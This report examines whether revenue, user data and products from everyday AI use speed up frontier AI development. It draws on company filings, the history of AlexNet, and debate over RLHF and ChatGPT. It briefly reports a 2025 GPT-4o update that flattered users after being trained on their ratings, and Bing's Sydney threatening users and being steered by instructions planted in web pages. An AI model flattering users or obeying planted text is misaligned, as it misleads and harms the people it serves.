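*Breaking Barriers* (2025) suggests why transfer is uneven. It labelled the steps in models' reasoning and found that mathematics and code involve similar mixtures of steps, while tasks that depend on knowledge involve a very different mixture from code.

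Demand for coding therefore seems likely to improve models' coding widely and their mathematics to some extent. Its effects on other abilities are much less certain. This supports the earlier distinction between the insurer's code repairs and its letters. However, these experiments mostly used models far smaller than those companies sell, and transfer may improve with scale.

### Specialists against generalists

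Early specialist language models did not keep up with general ones, which suggests that useful skills depend on general ability. In 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on a roughly even mixture of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, which had no special financial training. On questions that require several steps of reasoning about company reports, GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and BloombergGPT 43. BloombergGPT did slightly better at identifying the names of people and organisations, scoring 61 to GPT-4's 57.

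General models have also beaten specialised ones in medicine. Microsoft researchers showed in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) that GPT-4 with better prompts beat Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2 per cent, well ahead of the best medical model. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* cautions that such results do not show that medical training is useless, because the general models are also newer and larger. In LiveMedBench, for example, MedGemma 27B, a small medical model, scored 5.9 per cent, about the same as the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

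The most careful comparison of products favours a specialist tool over general-purpose models. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a tool for looking up clinical answers. They asked 149 physicians to choose between pairs of unlabelled answers in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. OpenEvidence's margin was largest, at 39 points, on the quality of its sources.

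OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent the surveys, and about half the physicians had accounts with it. Its lead on accuracy fell to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, an independent set. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also cites a paper that reached the opposite conclusion, and a reply attributing that result to the paper's limited benchmarks. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering for a particular group of users, the same kind of improvement as the interfaces and specialist data described earlier. If they are right, a company can make AI much more useful to doctors without making any model more general.

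AlphaFold is a clearer case of usefulness without general ability. Google DeepMind's system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold can't write a letter or plan an experiment. Its success depended on a well-defined problem and decades of laboratory measurements to learn from, and few customers have both.

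Coding shows how a specialised skill can merge with general ability. DeepSeek Coder 33B and the general-purpose Yi-34B are almost the same size and came out on the same day in November 2023, but the coding model scores 21 points lower on Epoch's index. By February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI named as a coding model, had the highest score at the time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, from June, scores within half a point of the general model that preceded it. The index includes many coding tests, which favours such models, but developers now appear to build their coding products from their best general models.

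### Keeping the benefits without the generality

Several people have proposed building AI that is useful but lacks whatever makes general intelligence dangerous. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* for "tool AI", which works out an answer and leaves the decision to a person. His example was Google Maps, which displays a route but does not drive the car.

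Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, updates the idea in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. AlphaFold is highly capable but narrow and has no autonomy, so he would allow it. To keep developers from combining all three, he would limit computing power and make legal liability stricter the closer a system comes to that combination.

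*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes an AI that is general but not autonomous. This "Scientist AI" has one part that forms theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. It has no goals of its own. It could help researchers, and could guard other AI systems by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. But a user could still ask it which action would best achieve some aim and connect its answers to software that carries them out, so its safety also depends on controlling how people use it.

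The usual reply is that customers will pay for the autonomy these proposals leave out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argues that agents are faster and cheaper because a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step, so competition will favour companies that use agents.

Some products of 2026 support his view. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. A person approving every step could not have kept up. The same model scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 per cent. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2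 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. This breadth is expensive, at $40 per million units of output, compared with a median of $10 on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

Everyday customers may not need this much capability. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the model is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. He relays Anthropic's advice to use Opus for most tasks and still smaller models for routine ones such as sorting documents. At its highest setting, Fable averages 44 minutes and $26.54 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. Physicians ask OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day, and it answers them but leaves the treatment to the doctor. This is close to what Karnofsky described, and there is clearly demand for it.

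So Gwern's reply holds for long, difficult projects but is much weaker for advice and routine work. Even the small models that Anthropic recommends for sorting documents are general, but that may reflect developers' costs more than what customers want. Training one broad model and selling it for a thousand purposes is cheaper than training a thousand narrow ones. Aguirre's limits could still allow the sale of these small models, which fall well short of the combination he considers dangerous. The insurer would still be able to use AI for its letters and could still ask for help with faulty code, but it might no longer be able to have an agent repair its software unattended for a week.

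## Company records: do revenue and user data from everyday use feed stronger models?

Everyday use can help develop stronger models because customers' payments can fund the work. That money became easier to follow in autumn 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and had to publish a prospectus showing its revenue, losses and the computing power it had agreed to buy. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

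### Following the insurer's payment

Customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates from the prospectus where the money went. For every $100 of revenue, Anthropic spent about $15 on running its Claude models for paying customers and about $19 on marketing and fees to partners that resell them. At least $36 went on computing power for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Salaries and everything else brought the total to about $104.

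If the insurer's payment followed this average pattern, more than a third of it bought computing power for research and internal use. But the average does not show what difference the payment made. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. It can afford its next training run whether or not one insurer renews. Security concerns can also limit training, and they led Anthropic to delay training a powerful new model, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

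The insurer's payment matters more as evidence of demand. Developers order much of their computing power long before they know how much customers will use, and Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Sales at October's pace would cover that amount, but not all of Anthropic's other costs as well. They would not cover later bills, which Tom's Hardware estimates will average $103 billion a year for the five largest contracts alone once suppliers deliver everything. These contracts make sense only if sales keep growing, and past sales are a large part of the reason to expect that.

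When investors value a company at many times its yearly revenue, extra sales can raise its value by more than the sales bring in. Observer put Anthropic's value at about $1.02 trillion, or 13 times its annualised revenue, based on a price of $78 a share, the top of the range the company first proposed. If investors kept to that ratio, an extra $1 million in yearly sales would add about $13 million to the company's value and make it easier to raise money. A loss of sales would have the opposite effect.

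Some of the money also reaches Anthropic's competitors. Amazon and Google are among its largest shareholders and sell it computing power, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, which develops the rival model Grok. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two data centres, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX was training the next Grok at one of those data centres. An insurer that buys Claude therefore helps to pay for a competitor's data centres, although SpaceX cannot train Grok on chips while Anthropic is renting them.

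### Customers or investors?

The latest revenue figures are mostly run rates, which project recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month, according to a filing cited in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief had publicly confirmed a figure close to $50 billion for September. Earlier reports of nearly $70 billion were about $20 billion too high, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

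The table shows how much of each company's operating costs its revenue covered. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% |
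| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | 38% |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | 48% |

Anthropic's 2026 figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI's 2025 figures come from an audited statement that reached the press unofficially, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from unnamed sources (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*; PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*). The two companies have also calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times, so comparisons are rough.

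In 2024, investors paid for almost everything Anthropic did. By the third quarter of 2026, its customers were covering nearly all its operating costs, while OpenAI's customers covered about half. The claim that customers pay for frontier research is therefore largely true of Anthropic now, though it was mostly false in 2024.

Not all of this revenue comes from everyday office work. Five customers, which Anthropic does not name, brought in about $8 billion, roughly a quarter of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that much of the company's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software as well as to handle office work. An insurer that uses Claude only to write letters probably spends far less than one whose programmers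 run agents all day.

### Who pays for the data centres?

After the first-quarter results of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77 per cent from 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total of the latest company guidance at $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of this spending goes on chips and data centres, but it also serves search, social media and ordinary cloud customers.

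AI subscriptions paid for only a small part of this spending. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), which counts slightly less spending than Fitzgerald does. Much of that cash came from advertising, online shopping and office software. These businesses would have existed without chatbots, and their owners could have kept investing for some time on little more than a belief in AI's future.

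The four companies' operations brought in only $1.3 billion more than the companies invested in those months of 2026, down from $144.3 billion in the same months of 2025. Bank of America estimates that the large data-centre companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027 and run about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). They would then have to draw on reserves or raise money from lenders and shareholders who expect AI customers to pay eventually. Revenue from everyday use may therefore influence investment more in the next few years than it did in the last few.

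Reports in December that OpenAI's autumn sales had fallen short contributed to a fall in technology shares, because OpenAI is a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. South Korea's main share index dropped 5.2 per cent in a day. But NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* cautions that slower sales do not automatically mean a collapse in demand for chips. The reports' unnamed sources blamed the shortfall largely on the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Better models also bring in revenue, so the fact that revenue and model quality have risen together does not show how much revenue contributed to the better models.

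### How much sooner?

A simple formula converts extra investment into time. Suppose investment doubles every *T* years, and something permanently raises it by a fraction *x*, so that each year's spending is 1 + *x* times what it would have been. Every later level of investment then arrives earlier by

date shift = *T* × log₂(1 + *x*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. A lasting increase of 100 per cent is one doubling, so it brings every level forward by *T*. When investment grows by 77 per cent a year, *T* is about 1.2 years, and the latest guidance gives nearly the same figure. At that rate, a lasting increase of 5 per cent brings every level forward by about a month.

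The dispute over everyday use is therefore largely about how much of the investment it causes. If a quarter of today's spending would not exist without everyday use, everyday use has raised spending by a third, because the other three-quarters would have been there anyway. The table gives the result for several shares, and the last column shows the result if investment grows more slowly.

| Share of investment that everyday use causes | Time gained at 77% growth a year | Time gained at 30% growth a year |
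|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 months | 2.3 months |
| 10% | 2.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 25% | 6 months | 13 months |
| 50% | 15 months | 32 months |
| 80% | 34 months | 74 months |

A given share matters more when investment grows slowly, because the industry would need longer to make up for its loss.

The formula also provides a check on the invented figures in the comparison of four products. To bring the frontier forward by the assumed four weeks through money alone, a coding assistant would have to raise investment by about 4.5 per cent, or roughly $33 billion a year. A leading product might manage that if its revenue were additional and also attracted investors, but an extra assistant that mostly took customers from existing ones would add far less. Bringing the frontier forward by one week, the point at which the assistant's harm and benefit were roughly equal, would take about $8 billion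 a year. The translation app would need to add more than $1 billion a year to bring it forward by even one day. For the insurer, $1 million a year would bring it forward by about 76 seconds if all of it became extra investment, or by about a quarter of an hour if investors added ten dollars for each of the insurer's.

These figures leave out any help that an assistant gives to AI researchers, and they depend on some generous assumptions:

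- General intelligence arrives when investment reaches a certain level. If it also needs ideas that money cannot hurry, extra investment brings it forward by less.
- Extra money buys extra computing power. When suppliers are already late, as Microsoft's were, some of the money may only raise prices.
- Investment keeps growing at the same rate. If demand from customers raises the growth rate itself, the gain becomes larger every year. For example, investment that grows by 77 per cent a year reaches about five and a half times its starting level in three years. At 40 per cent a year, it would take about five.

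### Can hopes pay on their own?

Safe Superintelligence is the best-known case of a developer that raised money without a product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September. In April 2025 the press reported that it had raised a further $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Investors were evidently willing to fund the distant goal of superintelligence without any everyday products along the way.

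These amounts are small for a frontier developer, however. Anthropic spent about twice that $3 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Investors in Safe Superintelligence had also seen ChatGPT find a mass market, so everyday use had influenced their hopes. The company's history shows that one developer can operate without products while others have them, but not how much money the industry would attract if no developer had any.

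Anthropic's early funding is similarly ambiguous. The company had only $41 million in revenue in 2023, but Amazon and Google were prepared to invest billions in it, probably for the prospect of both general intelligence and a large cloud customer.

The financial records make both the lowest and highest shares in the table look unlikely. A share of 5 per cent is hard to believe now that customers cover nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs and half of OpenAI's. The two companies' combined revenue run rate already equals about 18 per cent of the four large companies' planned spending for 2026, before counting the effect on investors. A share of 80 per cent is hard to reconcile with the cash those four companies earn from older businesses. Nobody has measured the share directly, but one between 10 and 50 per cent would fit the records, and would mean that everyday use brings frontier models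 forward by between two months and a little over a year.

### Revenue as a forecast

Forecasters also use revenue to estimate when general intelligence will arrive. The AI Futures Project treats it as one input, and its scenario *AI 2027* follows the revenue of a fictional leading developer. Revenue has an advantage over benchmarks for this purpose, because developers can tune a model to a well-known test more easily than they can persuade thousands of companies to keep paying for a useless product.

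But a forecast also needs estimates of how much revenue general intelligence would bring and how fast sales will grow until then. Suppose general intelligence arrives when a developer earns $1 trillion a year, a threshold invented for illustration. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold in both 2024 and 2025. If its run rate kept growing at that pace from October 2026, it would pass $1 trillion in about 13 months. At the third quarter's pace of 47 per cent in three months, it would take about 20 months. If revenue doubled each year, it would take more than three and a half years. Raising the threshold to $10 trillion would add one year at the fastest of these rates and more than three at the slowest.

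Short-term changes in revenue can also be misleading. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, so use can grow faster than revenue. A forecaster who extended the company's rapid third-quarter growth would not have predicted the two flat months that followed. If revenue also funds AI progress, extending the revenue trend cannot show whether revenue causes that progress or only predicts it.

### Serving customers or doing research

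Popular products can slow research, because the chips that serve users could often be used for research instead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on serving users and $5 billion on research. Most of the research spending paid for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of models that OpenAI sold.

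Anthropic appears to have divided its spending on computing power similarly in 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of the year, at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's spending went to serving paying customers, up to another 7 per cent to free access, and at least 66 per cent to training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool for all these activities and does not disclose how it decides between them. In the prospectus, it describes a shortage in which "customer demand exceeds available compute".

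If demand from paying customers had doubled during this shortage and Anthropic had met it without buying more computing power, the research share would have fallen by about two-fifths, from 66 to 39 per cent. But Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown nearly fourfold in a year, and at that rate research would recover its former level in less than five months. This is an upper estimate of the delay, because a developer short of computing power can also limit its customers' use or rent more chips.

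In the third quarter, Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts and helped turn an operating profit into a loss. Meeting demand for its products used money that the company could have spent on research later.

Over a longer period, research has grown along with sales. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, while its spending on serving customers a little more than doubled. Its spending on computing power for training, research and internal use rose fivefold, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion. The share of computing spending that went to serving paying customers fell from at most 44 per cent to at most 27 per cent. Some of that fall may reflect the shortage of computing power, since Anthropic could not serve all the customers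 who wanted more. Even so, a popular product seems to slow research for months at most and then help pay for more of it.

### What users teach a model

A developer earns revenue from its users and can also use their conversations to train models. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings show which answers people like, and the developer can train a separate model to predict these ratings, then use its predictions as a reward in training. A coding session can be more informative, because the developer may be able to see whether the program ran and passed its tests, and whether the user kept the change.

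The terms of service determine which users supply this material. In August 2025 Anthropic asked people with free, Pro and Max accounts to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. It would keep the data of those who agreed for up to five years, instead of the usual 30 days. The change did not apply to business accounts or to companies that connect their own software to Claude. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business data by default.

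Revenue and data come largely from different users. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use. An insurer, for example, pays Anthropic but supplies no conversations for training unless it agrees to. A student with a free account may supply conversations without paying. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS. More than a billion people a week therefore use it without paying, though advertisements shown to them may bring in some revenue.

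The code editor Cursor offers a well-documented example of a gain from user data. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and in September 2025 the company described how it trained the underlying model on whether users accepted the suggestions. In the simplest version of the method, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

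0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of the user accepting it is above 25 per cent. Cursor reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. So users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. That makes the model more useful day to day, but gives little reason to think it became more capable at anything else.

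OpenAI had a worse experience with ratings. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Such ratings can favour flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update had done well in the usual automatic tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

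More user data of this kind would have made the problem worse, because the ratings measured whether an answer pleased people rather than whether it was right. Data from coding sessions could do more to make models stronger, because a program either passes its tests or fails. But the tests have to be good, and developers can also set such exercises without customers. User data therefore seems to link everyday use to the frontier less strongly than revenue does, except where developers find real problems in it that they would not have thought to set.

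## Historical cases: graphics cards for games, human-feedback training and ChatGPT

Company accounts show who pays for frontier AI now, but not whether developers would have got as far without those customers. Older cases help somewhat, because enough time has passed to see their consequences.

### Gamers and AlexNet

Customers can speed up AI without being interested in it. A video game calculates the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, mostly by repeating the same simple arithmetic, so companies such as Nvidia built graphics cards that do many of these calculations at once. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, also consists mostly of simple arithmetic that a chip can do in parallel. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its cards for other calculations. Nvidia intended it for scientists and engineers, but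 it was gamers who bought enough of the cards to keep them cheap.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. Training on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses at what each picture showed, AlexNet was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time and the runner-up 26.2 per cent. Most computer vision researchers soon switched to neural networks, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

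Without gamers, somebody could still have trained such a network, but it would probably have cost much more. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores for three days to train a large network on images from YouTube. A year later, researchers at Stanford and Nvidia trained one of similar size in a few days on three machines fitted with graphics cards. As a hypothetical example, if gaming cards did ten times as much useful work per dollar as other chips, and work per dollar doubled every two years, a university team with a fixed budget would have had to wait between six and seven years for other chips to catch up, though a company willing to spend ten times as much could have started immediately.

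Film studios, oil companies and weather forecasters also needed parallel computing, though they bought far fewer machines than gamers did. Google began designing its own AI chips in 2013, but by then AlexNet had given it a good reason to. Gamers probably brought modern neural networks forward by at least a year or two, but by less than the six or seven years in the example, though nobody can check that estimate.

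Gamers' money, unlike the insurer's payment, helped fund AI in a way hardly anyone had planned, so it would be rash to call any popular product irrelevant to AI.

### How human-feedback training works

Human-feedback training, or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), is a more disputed case because the people who developed it were trying to make AI safer. A raw language model only continues text. If you ask it for the capital of France, it may reply with more quiz questions. RLHF turns it into an assistant in three steps:

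1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to each of many further requests, and people rank them. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

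In the second step, developers usually assume that people's choice between answers A and B depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*:

chance that people prefer A = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores three points more, 95 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. In the third step, the developer usually subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from the one produced in the first step. Without the penalty, the model may learn strange answers that score well only because they exploit mistakes in the reward model.

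In 2022, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The people it hired to compare answers preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Applying RLHF to the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. RLHF made the models' existing abilities much easier to use.

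### Why safety researchers developed it

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explains why he worked on human-feedback training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to train it to act in ways that people rated highly. The alternative was to specify human values formally. He expected simple versions of his approach to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But most researchers he talked to thought human ratings were too expensive to be practical, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. He hoped a working version would get them to start working on fixes.

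Christiano considered using automatic ratings in the first project, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. In that project, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. A trial on language models in 2017 did not look promising. Geoffrey Irving then built up a larger team that completed its first language-model project in 2019, and Christiano's follow-up work brought the method close to commercial use.

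Christiano still defends the work. He says researchers must implement basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems, and they learn more from building a system than from arguing about how it will fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. He also thinks it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

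### Did RLHF make ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. In early February, Google and Microsoft announced rival chatbots within a day of each other. Nielsen says that RLHF was crucial to the launch, because earlier chatbots were often offensive and ChatGPT was polite enough for users, governments and the media.

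Christiano published his defence, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, less than two months after the launch. He wrote that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. The main critic in the comments, apparently the "Oliver" of a footnote Christiano added later, found this baffling. The critic thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for more than two years without comparable success.

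Christiano pointed out that the underlying model had also improved a good deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that most people hadn't noticed how far language models had come. To isolate the effect of RLHF, the commenters compared two models that OpenAI sold to software developers. The company had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and had used RLHF on its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter found the newer model about as good as ChatGPT, although it caused far less excitement, which suggests that the chat window mattered. Another had tested the older model on dialogue and found ChatGPT much better.

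This comparison is limited because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the text it trained them on. Both models also learned from human ratings (some researchers call both methods "RLHF"), so the comparison cannot show how well a chatbot would have done without any human feedback.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which early users knew as Sydney, seemed to offer a better test. It insulted and threatened some users, and Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Oliver called the result "economically unviable". Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Users could also steer it by planting text on web pages that it would find in a search. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the product on the market, so "unviable" was too strong. But the episode suggests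 that a company is worse off when it can't control its model.

One commenter guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only slightly but does much more to prevent bad ones. That would explain how its benefit could look modest in ordinary comparisons and still matter a great deal to a company worried about its reputation.

### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano was sure that somebody would have used RLHF eventually. John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful products. Oliver replied that Schulman also cared about safety, so Christiano might have been able to talk him out of using RLHF. Oliver thought RLHF teams in organisations Christiano had not influenced would be better evidence.

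Such teams were hard to find in 2022. Oliver did not count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. That September, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind published a chatbot called Sparrow that also used RLHF, but Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and was one of the project's leaders. Others might still have thought of the method, but once a few people have spread an idea through the field, it is hard to tell who would have found it without them.

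Critics also objected that if RLHF was coming anyway, developing it early did little harm but may not have done much good either. Christiano answered that an early start let safety researchers move on to the next problem before the method had much commercial value. He conceded that most of the follow-up work did not succeed with the models of the time. He had expected methods such as debate to start working with models about a hundred times smaller than those they turned out to need. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, since safety researchers could have worked on other approaches while waiting for somebody else to develop RLHF.

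*Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* takes a less favourable view of the method, arguing that its effect on capabilities outgrew its effect on safety. OpenAI's trouble in 2025 with ChatGPT flattering users is consistent with that argument.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have gained little time, even if nobody else had developed it. People would have continued to underestimate language models, and progress would have been slower at first. Once they noticed what the models could do, investment would have grown much faster from a lower starting level, which he thought would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

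Suppose nobody can raise more than $100 billion for a single training run. If the largest runs already cost $10 billion, developers can increase their spending only tenfold. If the largest runs cost $1 billion, they can still increase it a hundredfold, and might do so within a few years. Christiano would rather have runs already be expensive by the time AI can transform society, because that leaves less room for a sudden jump. He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous.

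AlexNet fits the idea of an overhang well. Cheap graphics cards had been on sale for years before most AI researchers used them, and results then improved abruptly. But gamers had already paid for those cards. Manufacturers make many of today's AI chips only because AI companies order them, so a long period of weak demand would leave fewer chips available when a new idea arrived, though untried methods could still accumulate.

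The argument also allows for some net delay. If catching up cancelled three-quarters of an eight-week delay, two weeks would remain. Because studying nearly dangerous systems is valuable, there is reason to spend a long time with them once they exist, but this does not require reaching them early.

### How many weeks was ChatGPT worth?

Oliver guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first found this implausible and asked about total investment. Oliver guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, counting spending inside large companies. He supposed that investment varies by about half from year to year and that products account for half of this variation. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for only 8 to 20 per cent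 of that to have a $10 billion effect.

Christiano probably accepted the figure because, on such a broad definition, it meant a rise of only 2 to 5 per cent. He estimated that such a rise would bring general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would do three to five times as much to shorten timelines as other AI spending, because more of it would go directly toward general intelligence. He also allowed for a small chance that the race had had a drastic effect.

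The table also includes a guess from a separate discussion in 2023.

| What the guess covers | Whose guess | General intelligence comes sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's part in RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | a few days |
| A 2 to 5 per cent rise in investment | Christiano | 1 to 2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Oliver | 8 to 16 weeks |
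| The existence of Anthropic | another commenter | 3 to 5 months |

The first figure comes from Christiano's footnote, where he guesses that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent. Over four years, 0.3 per cent is a little over four days.

At the 77 per cent annual growth planned for 2026, the earlier date-shift formula turns a lasting rise of 2 to 5 per cent into a shift of about two to four and a half weeks, somewhat more than Christiano's guess. If each extra dollar counts three to five times, the shift is 5 to 20 weeks, a range that contains Oliver's. Total investment matters just as much. Another commenter thought Oliver's total was inflated and that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in 2023. A smaller total makes ChatGPT more important, since $10 billion is 20 per cent of $50 billion, which the formula turns into nearly 17 weeks.

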